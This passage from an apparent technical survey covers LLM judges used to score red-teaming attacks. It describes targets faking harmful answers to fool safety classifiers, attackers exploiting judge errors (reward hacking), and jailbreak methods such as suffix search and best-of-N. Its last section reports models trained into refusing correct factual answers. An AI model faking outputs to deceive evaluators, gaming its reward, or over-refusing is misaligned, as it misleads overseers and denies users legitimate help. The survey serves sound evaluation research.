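Few people can check a chemical recipe, so the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect fake answers. They tested the probes on mathematics problems reworded to sound sinister, where an exact check shows whether a model has given a wrong answer to a problem it can solve. The probes had F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) between 0.73 and 0.96 for three models with 32 billion parameters, but 0.08 for one with 4 billion. On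 the harmful requests, the probes flagged over 99% of the larger models' fakes, compared with fewer than 5% of ordinary answers to harmless questions. The probes need access to the target's internals, so a developer can't use them on a model available only through an API.

Faking can also mislead an automated attack. In a test with 50 harmful requests, a search algorithm looked for text to append to each request that would make Qwen3-32B begin its reply by agreeing. When Qwen3-32B was told to fake, the search succeeded immediately, and the safety classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, scored the outputs as harmful. The probe flagged 96% of those outputs as fake.

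The search optimised for an agreeable opening, not the classifier's score, so this isn't quite judge exploitation. An attacker policy rewarded by that classifier would probably learn little from such a target, since nearly every attempt would earn the same reward. A target that fakes only sometimes could be worse, because the attacker could raise its reward by learning which prompts trigger faking. Lyu and colleagues had to plant judge-fooling patterns in their mathematics model, but some targets may already write convincing fakes often enough that no planting is needed.

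### Comparing judges with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels across several attacks and four open-weight targets: two Gemma models with 1 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B. The attacks use 100 harmful requests drawn at random from HarmBench. None of the attack methods trains an attacker policy, but some use a judge during the attack.

| Attack method | How it works | Use of a judge during the attack |
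|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the request unchanged, with repeated sampling | None |
| Suffix search | Changes a string added to the request until the target is likely to agree | None |
| Iterative rewriting | A second language model keeps rewriting the request | Classed as none, although the paper's description includes feedback from a judge |
| Best-of-N | Makes random character changes, up to 10,000 tries per request | Selects the output most likely to be harmful according to the judge |
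| Judge-guided suffix search | Adds the judge's score to the suffix search | Optimises the score directly |

Best-of-N gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake, even though it doesn't learn anything about the judge. If a judge wrongly marks one in 10,000 failed attempts as a success and its errors are independent, then 10,000 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Judge-guided search can move towards whatever the judge scores highly. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning also moves towards high scores, and it gives the judge many chances to make a mistake along the way.

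A judge called StrongREJECT first screened all the outputs, and people labelled only those it flagged, because labelling everything would have spent most of the budget on obvious refusals. The labellers saw the original request and the target's reply, and rated the reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. The ratings measured willingness to comply, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. The false positives in this study are therefore refusals and evasions. A stricter definition that also excluded useless text would lower StrongREJECT's precision further.

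The preprint of *A Coin Flip for Safety* contains some numerical errors. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and obtained another 4,272 labels through a commercial platform. They checked 90 of the platform's labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful. The two batches total 6,642, which matches the paper's ICML 2026 abstract, but the preprint gives 6,442 in one place. Of these outputs, 1,437 (22%) counted as harmful. The preprint prints 78% beside that count, apparently because the harmful and harmless percentages were swapped. It also describes the split as relatively balanced, which fits neither percentage.

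If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the outputs StrongREJECT flagged were false positives. That share depends on which attacks and targets produced the outputs, so it isn't a general estimate of StrongREJECT's precision.

To test four other judges, the researchers selected 2,746 outputs with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples for each pair of attack and target, so guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the outputs that direct prompting produced from Llama 3.1 8B, and on 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for a success would not have helped much. On Llama's outputs, the judge JailJudge had an AUC (0.5 is chance) between 0.48, for the judge-guided search, and 0.64, for the plain suffix search. The preprint gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in its text and 53% in a figure caption.

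The human ratings of flagged outputs stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, and the judges' accuracy did not consistently improve. The researchers suggest that the attacks may be optimising for quirks of the judges. But that should raise the judges' scores, which didn't rise consistently either. Another possible explanation, which the researchers partly accept, is that people rated only flagged outputs, so even the early samples left out most refusals. An attack could therefore produce more real failures per hundred attempts without changing the average rating of its flagged outputs.

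### Correcting the success rate

Because the judge's precision differs between attacks, false positives can change which attack looks best. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's outputs. In an example comparing best-of-N, direct prompting and suffix search, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards. With invented numbers, an attack with a 90% success rate and a precision of 0.2 drops to 18%, while one with a 60% success rate and a precision of 0.5 drops to 30%.

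For single attempts, the corrected success rate is the share of attempts that really succeeded and that the judge counted as successes. It leaves out successful attacks that the judge missed, so it's a lower bound on the true rate. The correction needs a separate estimate of the judge's precision for each attack and target, because a shared estimate would shrink every success rate by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

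The correction can't repair a reward used for training, because real and false successes would still earn the same amount.

Evaluations often count a goal as achieved once a judge flags a single output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each goal. At a precision of 0.22, one flagged output has a 22% chance of being a real success. If errors were independent, ten flagged outputs would have a 92% chance of including at least one real success (1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92). The true figure is probably lower, since a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request may well misclassify similar replies.

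### Panels that agree and are wrong

Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings. The researchers also tested whether agreement among judges indicates a correct verdict. Their concordance score is one minus the entropy of the panel's vote:

$$S = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of judges that call an output harmful. With four judges, concordance is 1 for a unanimous vote, about 0.19 for three against one, and 0 for a tie. Across the 100 requests, high average concordance didn't reliably go with high accuracy. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

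Another test measured each judge's accuracy on the outputs that all the other judges got wrong. Three of the judges had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, but only between 17% and 30% on these outputs. The judge being tested usually made the same mistake as the others. Mistakes in the human labels may explain some of this, because a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong.

The researchers found that the judges were more accurate on some requests than others. Keeping only the 41 requests with the highest accuracy raised the judges' average to 70%, but this is probably optimistic for new outputs because the same labels were used to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. Training an attacker only on goals like these might reduce false rewards, but it would leave out harms that are hard to judge. The researchers give subtle propaganda as an example.

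### Are judges really no better than a coin flip?

Other comparisons with human labels give much higher figures, so the paper's claim that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip is too broad. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 labelled outputs from the validation set for HarmBench's classifier. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful outputs (its recall, or TPR) with a precision of 0.835. General language models prompted to act as judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94 but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful outputs. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) reports accuracies of 70% to 93% for four judges on 300 examples from another benchmark, before any changes meant to confuse the judges.

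The screening in *A Coin Flip for Safety* probably accounts for part of the gap. It removed the outputs StrongREJECT correctly recognised as harmless, many of which would have been easy for other judges too. Suppose a judge is right on all of 900 plain refusals and on 55 of 100 outputs another judge has flagged. Its accuracy is 95.5% overall but 55% on the flagged outputs. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to attacks and targets producing text unlike the examples used to validate judges, and that may also be true. Separating the two explanations would take human labels on a random sample of all outputs, including those the screening removed.

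The screened outputs are still the right ones to study if a developer plans to use a second judge to check the first one's successes. Suppose 22% of the first judge's successes are real, and the second judge correctly identifies 57% of the real ones and 57% of the false ones. Requiring both judges to agree would raise precision only from 22% to 27% and would discard 43% of the real successes.

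## Ways to combine several judges into one reward

A developer can combine several judges' verdicts into one reward by requiring two judges to agree, averaging the scores, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the judges disagree. These rules only make sense if the judges use comparable scales, and judges built by different people for different purposes often don't.

### Putting the scores on one scale

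A judge is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are real failures. Two judges can rank outputs equally well and still differ in how often they count an output as a success. When Liu and colleagues compared Jev and the fine-tuned Laya with Opus 4.8's verdicts, the two had almost the same AUC, 0.974 and 0.971. But at the thresholds the researchers used, Jev counted only 66.5% of the breaks that Opus credited, while Laya counted 84%. The published figures also imply that Jev flagged about 1% of the exchanges that Opus did not credit, compared with about 5% for Laya.

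Mismatched scales affect each rule differently. If one judge spreads its scores from 0 to 1 while another keeps everything between 0.4 and 0.6, the mean mostly follows the first judge, even if the second is more accurate. If one judge scores everything lower than the others do, the minimum is always that judge's score and the others have no effect. A variance penalty can lower the reward even when two judges rank every output identically. If one judge gives a score of $a$ and the other always gives $a/2$, the variance is $a^2/16$, so the largest deductions go to the attempts that both judges rank highest.

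Another problem is that reward models trained on human preferences have an arbitrary zero point. Their training depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to both scores doesn't affect training. Two models trained on the same data can therefore end up with different zero points.

The simplest fix is to run every judge on a fixed set of outputs, then subtract each judge's mean score and divide by its standard deviation. This equalises the spreads, but it gives a judge that is no better than chance as much influence as an excellent one. If human labels are available, a developer can instead fit a curve for each judge that converts its score into the probability that people would call the output a real failure. A useless judge then gives nearly the same score to everything, close to the base rate, and has little effect on how the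 mean ranks the attempts. But if the reward is the minimum score instead of the mean, that judge caps every reward at roughly the base rate. The fitted curves also become less accurate as training changes what the attacker writes, so they need fresh labels from time to time.

### What each rule rewards

For $k$ judges with scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and mean score $\bar{s}$, the three rules that use the scores directly are

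$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i s_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i s_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = \bar{s} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

The last one subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the developer chooses. A majority vote converts each score to a yes or no, here with a threshold of 0.5, and gives a reward of 1 if more than half are yes. The table applies all four rules to three invented outputs, with $\lambda = 1$.

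| Output | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Fools judge 1 only | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fools all three | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1 |

Used alone, judge 1 ranks both false positives above the real failure. Every panel rule moves the output that fools only judge 1 to the bottom, but none ranks the output that fools all three judges below the real failure, because all three make the same mistake.

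Combining judges can have a large effect on training. If these three outputs were a complete GRPO group, using judge 1 alone would give the real failure an advantage of −1.27, so the update would make it less likely. Using the mean would raise its advantage to +0.29, and using the minimum would raise it to +0.40. The output that fools all three judges would get about +1 under either rule, so training would still reinforce it more strongly than the real failure.

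The variance penalty in this example is fairly mild. Three scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above about 0.22, and $\lambda$ would have to be about 2 to lower the second output's penalised mean to its minimum score of 0.15. Reward models whose scores have no fixed limits can disagree by much more, so a $\lambda$ that works well in one experiment may be far too large or too small in another.

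An exact check can be a condition for getting any reward at all, instead of one vote among several:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = v \cdot g$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the attempt passes the check and 0 if it doesn't, and $g$ is a graded score, which can itself come from a panel. Liu and colleagues' check for a prescribed phone number works this way. If the attack text contains the number, the graded score depends on how confidently the personal-data detector misses it; otherwise the reward is zero.

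A language-model judge can apply a similar gate by giving zero to any reply it classifies as a refusal. This gate can fail in ways that an exact check can't, because a language model decides what counts as a refusal.

### What the rules cost

With the minimum, a false negative from one judge is enough to give a real failure a low reward. If two judges score a real failure 0.90 and a third misses it and gives 0.20, the mean is 0.67 and the penalised mean is 0.56, but the minimum is 0.20, barely above the 0.15 of the false positive in the table. An attacker trained on the minimum would learn to avoid real weaknesses that even one judge fails to recognise.

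Ready-made judges can differ widely in accuracy. Before choosing a reward model, Guo and colleagues tested four safety classifiers on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests. The classifiers caught between 51% and 98% of the harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 87%, with a false positive rate of 14%, and ShieldGemma caught 51%, with a false positive rate of 20%.

A panel that required both of these judges to flag a request could catch at most 51% of harmful requests. If their errors were independent, it would catch 44% and wrongly flag 2.8% of harmless ones, so the ratio of true to false positive rates would rise from about 6 for Llama Guard 4 alone to about 16. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, the false positive rate would stay at 14% and the ratio would fall to 3.6, so adding the second judge would lower precision as well as recall. The strictest judge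 also varies by benchmark. On a benchmark of real user prompts, ShieldGemma caught a larger share of the harmful ones than either version of Llama Guard. These tests used requests, and the figures may differ for replies.

Votes and thresholds also leave many groups without a learning signal. If 2% of attempts succeed and the panel counts them all correctly, 85% of GRPO groups of eight contain no success. If a stricter panel counts only half the successes, 92% of groups contain no counted success. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an attacker trained on a judge's graded score succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 82% for the same attacker trained on a yes/no version of the score.

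Graded scores keep some variation in these groups, but the variation may be mostly noise. If all eight attempts failed and their scores differ by 0.01, dividing by the standard deviation turns those tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Liu and colleagues limit this by adding a constant to the denominator:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + 0.1}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. An attempt one standard deviation above the mean gets an advantage of 0.8 when $\sigma$ is 0.4, but only 0.09 when $\sigma$ is 0.01. They drop a group altogether if $\sigma$ is below 0.001. Graded rewards also pay for near misses, such as a reply that partly engages with the request, so the average reward can rise without any increase in real failures.

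Each added judge also takes time and money, because it has to score every attempt. A training run in Liu and colleagues' system has 50 rounds with 12 attempts at each of four goals, or 2,400 attempts in total. An extra judge that takes 3.6 seconds per call, as Opus typically did on the phone-number check, would add 2.4 hours if the calls ran one after another. Laya, which took 27 milliseconds per call on a different task, would add about a minute at that speed. Running the judges in parallel saves time, but the developer still pays for all of them.

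### Experiments with preference reward models

The experiments that established these rules for language models tested whether combining preference reward models could prevent the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured in chat models. None of these experiments involved attacker models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean. They followed the 2022 design, in which a gold reward model stands in for people. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the chat model had 1.4 billion, and most of the proxy reward models had 44 million. The five proxies in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of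 the preference labels, because human annotators disagree roughly that often.

With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles beat the average single reward model's final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where a reward model's arbitrary zero lies, so the direction of the gain is more informative than its size. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

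Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the minimum and the penalised mean reduced it but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the KL weight had to be 20 times larger, which kept the gold score considerably lower.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the chat model trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. This fits the idea that a model trained on the mean moves towards answers that some reward models overrate. Because the penalty directly rewards low variance, low variance alone isn't evidence of good answers. Better evidence is that the gold score didn't fall.

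Ensembles of four or five reward models did about equally well, and both were noticeably better than ensembles of three. Using an ensemble added to the gains from larger reward models and more preference data.

Five copies of a large reward model take up a lot of memory. A reward model consists of a large network, the encoder, that turns text into a list of numbers, and a small linear head that turns those numbers into a score. To save memory, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained one encoder with three heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The encoder and the chat model each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion.

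Over three random seeds, the three-headed model reached about the same gold score as an ensemble of three separate reward models. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. The three-headed model also needed only one pass through the preference data, while the researchers gave each separate model three. They chose three members partly because they read Coste and colleagues as finding no gain from more, but that earlier paper reports a clear gain from a fourth. Three heads on one encoder can also differ in fewer ways than three full models, because every head misses any feature of the text that the encoder fails to represent.

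Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, reduce compute in another way. The developer trains several reward models, then averages their weights into a single model that scores every output during the attacker's training. With only one score per output, the developer can't compute a minimum or a variance across judges. The models must also share an architecture, so a small safety classifier can't be merged with a large language model that follows a rubric.

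Later results for ensembles are less encouraging. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model with 7 billion parameters against ensembles of four reward models, using either the minimum score or a variance penalty. Both were baselines for a new method that penalises tokens the reward model's training data doesn't support. They report that most of the baselines still overoptimised, and note in particular that the ensembles had trouble with unfamiliar answers. A proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons between answers made up of supported tokens, but on only 58% when the answers contained unsupported ones. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Coste and colleagues, who needed a KL penalty as well as an ensemble to stop overoptimisation completely in reinforcement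 learning.

A panel for attacker training would probably combine ready-made judges with different architectures and training data, whereas these experiments combined near-copies of one model. Using more varied judges makes mismatched scales a bigger problem, but it may also make the judges less likely to share errors.

### Attackers trained on combined scores

In an early example of training on a mean, Beutel and colleagues (2024) averaged the scores of two judges, and their attackers mostly learned to satisfy one of them, the moderation classifier. Under a mean, an attempt with a perfect score from one judge and zero from the other still gets a reward of 0.5. A minimum or a product would have given those attempts zero, but it might also have left the attacker with very little to learn from, since even the best variant seldom met its specific goal. The two judges also measured different things,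 so the experiment didn't test whether one judge can correct another's mistakes.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) multiplies scores instead. GPT-4.1 rates the target's reply on several criteria, and the reply must be on topic and either harmful or detailed to earn a reward. An off-topic reply therefore earns almost nothing, however harmful it is, which addresses the wrong-goal errors that Liu and colleagues found. As worded, the rule might still reward a detailed, on-topic reply that is harmless. Separate rewards cover the attacker's prompt and, for attackers that reason before writing, the reasoning text. Several exact checks supplement GPT-4.1's ratings. GPT-4.1 gives all the ratings, so the method combines criteria more than judges, and a reply that misleads the model on one criterion may mislead it on the others too.

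The closest thing to a real panel is *Red-TTT* (2026), which continues to train the attacker at test time. Its reward adds three terms. The main one, with a weight of 2, is the HarmBench classifier's probability that the reply shows the behaviour the attacker is after. Another is a graded score from a prompted language model, which is zero if that model judges the reply to be a refusal. Because the terms are added, a reply that fools only the HarmBench classifier can still earn up to 2 from the main term, even if the language model judges it to be a refusal. *Red-TTT* also bases its final success rates on HarmBench's evaluation, so those rates are weak evidence that the attacker learned more than how to satisfy the classifier.

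None of these results shows whether combining judges helps an attacker find more real failures. Testing this would require comparing attackers that differ only in whether one judge or several supplied the reward, and no such comparison seems to have been published as of late 2026. Padmakumar and colleagues tried two judge models, but used only one per training run. Guo and colleagues trained DialTree on a single classifier's thresholded score and list ensembles of reward models as future work.

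## Why judges that share errors protect less

When all the judges make the same mistake on an output (a shared error), no rule for combining their scores can correct it. A panel therefore protects less when its judges' errors are more strongly correlated.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose $J$ judges score attempts on a common scale, and let $e_j$ be judge $j$'s error, meaning its score minus the score a perfect judge would give. Assume that each judge's errors average zero over the attempts at a goal and have variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The mean score then has the error $\bar{e} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j$. The variance of the sum contains $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$, so

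$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the panel grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, which adding judges cannot remove. The assumption of a zero average error matters little here, because if a judge scores every attempt at one goal too high by the same amount, GRPO cancels that amount when it subtracts the group mean.

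With $J$ independent judges, the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance as the real panel:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Four judges with a correlation of 0.65 count as 4/2.95, or about 1.36.

| Average correlation | 2 judges | 4 judges | 8 judges | Limit for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
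| 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.44 | 1.84 | 2.14 | 2.56 |
| 0.65 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.54 |

Adding a judge can also make the mean worse. If two judges' errors are independent, their mean has a lower error variance than the better judge alone as long as the worse judge's error variance is less than three times the better judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.65, that limit falls to 1.44 times.

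### Nine judges that counted as two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each sentence pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the reference.

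On the first dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391 and the effective number of independent judges was 2.18 (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five judges were enough to reach 1.96. The effective number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other datasets, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

To measure the effect of correlated errors, Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns as the real ones. On the first dataset, the simulated judges' majority vote was right on about 94% of items, while the real panel's was right on 72%. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, where the simulation predicted fewer than one. When all nine agreed on a label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

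The best single judge roughly matched the panel on the first dataset (71.8%) and beat it on the other three, by margins of 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. A developer would need reference labels to identify that judge. On the first dataset, dropping any one of six judges would have raised the panel's accuracy.

Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. A third method, which set the weights from the measured correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on another dataset.

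Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli drew a third of the items from those that divided people most, and 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong came from that third. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, since the effective number was only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. The study also counted every kind of error together, which is a bigger limitation for red teaming because the correlation between false positives alone could be higher or lower. The unanimous wrong verdicts in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that jailbreak judges share errors too.

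### What disagreement can't reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that without reference labels or further assumptions, a developer cannot detect the judges' shared errors from their scores.

In the simplest version of their model, each judge's error is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is a part that all the judges share and $u_j$ is the judge's own part, independent of $c$ and of the other judges' parts. Let $D$ be the disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores around their mean. Then

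$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

The part of the error that all judges share shifts every score by the same amount, so averaging doesn't reduce it and it adds nothing to the disagreement between judges. Disagreement measures only the errors that differ between judges, which averaging already reduces.

The two quantities always add up to $\sigma^2$. For four judges with $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.65$, the mean's error variance is 0.74 and the expected disagreement is 0.26. So if two panels have equally accurate judges, the panel that disagrees less has a higher error variance in its mean. Low disagreement can come from shared errors or from accurate judges, and the scores alone don't show which.

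The proof works by substitution. We can write any score as the attempt's true value plus the judge's error. If we change an attempt's true value by any amount and subtract the same amount from every judge's error on that attempt, the scores stay the same. Here is an invented example with three judges and two attempts.

| | Judges' scores | True value, case A | Errors, case A | True value, case B | Errors, case B |
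|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.2 | +0.7, +0.6, +0.5 |
| Attempt 2 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.5, −0.6, −0.7 |

In case A the panel ranks the attempts correctly, and in case B it ranks them backwards. Anything a developer could compute from the scores, including the mean, minimum, variance and majority vote, is the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs information from outside the panel, such as reference labels, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

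When a stronger judge stands in for reference labels, its own mistakes enter every measured error, so they look exactly like an error that the panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two stand-ins with independent errors would solve this, because only the panel's real error appears in both sets of measurements. In a simulation where the panel mean's true error variance was 0.625, a single noisy stand-in gave an estimate of 1.626, and a pair gave 0.623.

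Finding two such stand-ins is harder outside a simulation. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation with each other of 0.42 on mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, which are closer to what a red-team judge evaluates.

### How far a search can push the score

An attacker doesn't submit random attempts, so the average error matters less than the error on the attempts that score best. Afrin and Shihab study best-of-$n$ sampling, with $K$ candidates and the panel's mean as the score. If $v$ is the variance of the mean's error, then apart from any constant offset, the winner's score exceeds its true value on average by at most

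$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where the logarithm is natural. With $\sigma = 1$ and $K = 16$, the bound is 2.35 for one judge, 2.02 for four judges with a correlation of 0.65, and 1.18 for four independent judges.

Searching 16 candidates against one judge gives the same bound as searching about 43 against the four correlated judges, or 65,536 against four independent judges.

The true value lost by picking the wrong candidate averages at most twice the bound above. Both limits are for the worst case. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the winner's average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit.

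The bound assumes that the errors average zero over the candidates and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. Training can break these assumptions. Measuring the variance doesn't establish the second assumption, because a modest variance is compatible with rare, very large errors. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to adaptive searches, but only if both assumptions hold for each new candidate given everything observed earlier in the search.

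An attacker policy that keeps learning will tend to violate this condition. As it writes more of the false positives that the panel rewards, like the model in Lyu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the expected error of its next attempt rises above zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore exclude training in which the policy and the conditions on the errors change together. Their bound applies to picking the best of a batch from a fixed attacker, and a long training run can far exceed it.

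### Five judges on mathematics problems

Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with exact answers. They formed all 31 possible panels from five judges and had each panel choose among up to 32 answers per problem.

With 32 answers to choose from, the full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It more clearly reduced score inflation, the amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeded its true value, which fell by 0.107 on the study's scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

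None of the tested ways of combining the five judges was reliably better than the plain mean at finding correct answers. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems. The minimum, an uncertainty penalty and weights based on the judges' error covariances each did so for 13, and the single judge chosen in advance as the best did so for 9. These differences are well within what chance would produce.

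The answers came from a very weak model with 360 million parameters. It solved about 3% of problems per try, so only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the 32 tries. Real failures are also rare when an attacker faces a robust target, which makes the setting more relevant to red-teaming, but having so few correct answers makes it harder to compare rules.

In a separate test with four reward models from three families, the effective number was about 1.5. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, whose noise counts as shared error.

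### Differences before and during fine-tuning

The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in how they were fine-tuned. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked whether it helps to introduce differences earlier, during pretraining. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined each model's starting weights and its sample of the pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size. They used these to build two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with five different pretraining seeds and the other with a single pretraining seed and five fine-tuning seeds.

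The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each selected the best of 16 outputs, their selections differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed overrated each other's top-scoring outputs, which is what shared errors would produce.

Varying the pretraining seed helped a little. In best-of-$n$ sampling on a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting model 90% of the time for ensembles with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for single reward models. A second evaluator, which had not seen the preference data, also rated summaries higher when the pretraining seeds differed, but for chat answers there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

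In reinforcement learning, the ensembles with different pretraining seeds again worked better for summaries and chat. On a third task, which rewarded summaries for factual consistency with their source, the kind of ensemble made little difference. All the reward models for that task favoured very short summaries.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several other habits that even the more varied ensembles failed to stop:

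- Chat answers turned into lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data had this format, whether people had preferred them or not, and the share rose to about 50% after training.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the source.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency left out numbers, presumably because a missing number can't be wrong.

Their explanation is that ensemble members disagree most about borderline cases similar to their training data. Training the policy pushes its outputs well beyond those cases, to where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. In attacker training, a panel of judges could therefore look usefully diverse when validated on typical attacks but make the same errors on the strange text the attacker ends up writing.

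### When a panel shares a doubt

Judges can also share false negatives, and training can build these errors into a model's regular behavior. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" always received 0.5.

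At their normal threshold, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models in training hardly learned to abstain. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter, so that they accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. At this setting, the judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

A majority vote of five judges didn't fix this. The researchers set the panel to the same overall strictness and trained both models on its verdicts. The training questions included twelve about former states that each model had answered correctly, but the panel rejected eleven of Qwen's answers and ten of Llama's. On new questions after training, Qwen refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, and Llama refused to name 95%. They refused to name only 14% and 4% of present-day capitals, respectively.

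Strictness explains only part of the loss. The researchers also trained models on an answer key with random rejections, and these abstained about as often overall as the models trained on the panel. But the gap between former and present-day states was larger under the panel than under random rejections, by 46 percentage points for Qwen and 37 for Llama.

The panel classified answers better than any single judge. Its AUC was 0.96 on Qwen's answers and 0.90 on Llama's, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 and 0.82 to 0.87 for single judges. It still had the blind spot because its members shared it. Among four of the judges, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

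Rejecting only a few answers made Llama refuse much more often. In another experiment, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections and then set the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers by hand. When they accepted all twelve, Llama refused 31% of the unseen former-state capitals. Rejecting four raised this to 85%, and rejecting all twelve raised it to 97%.

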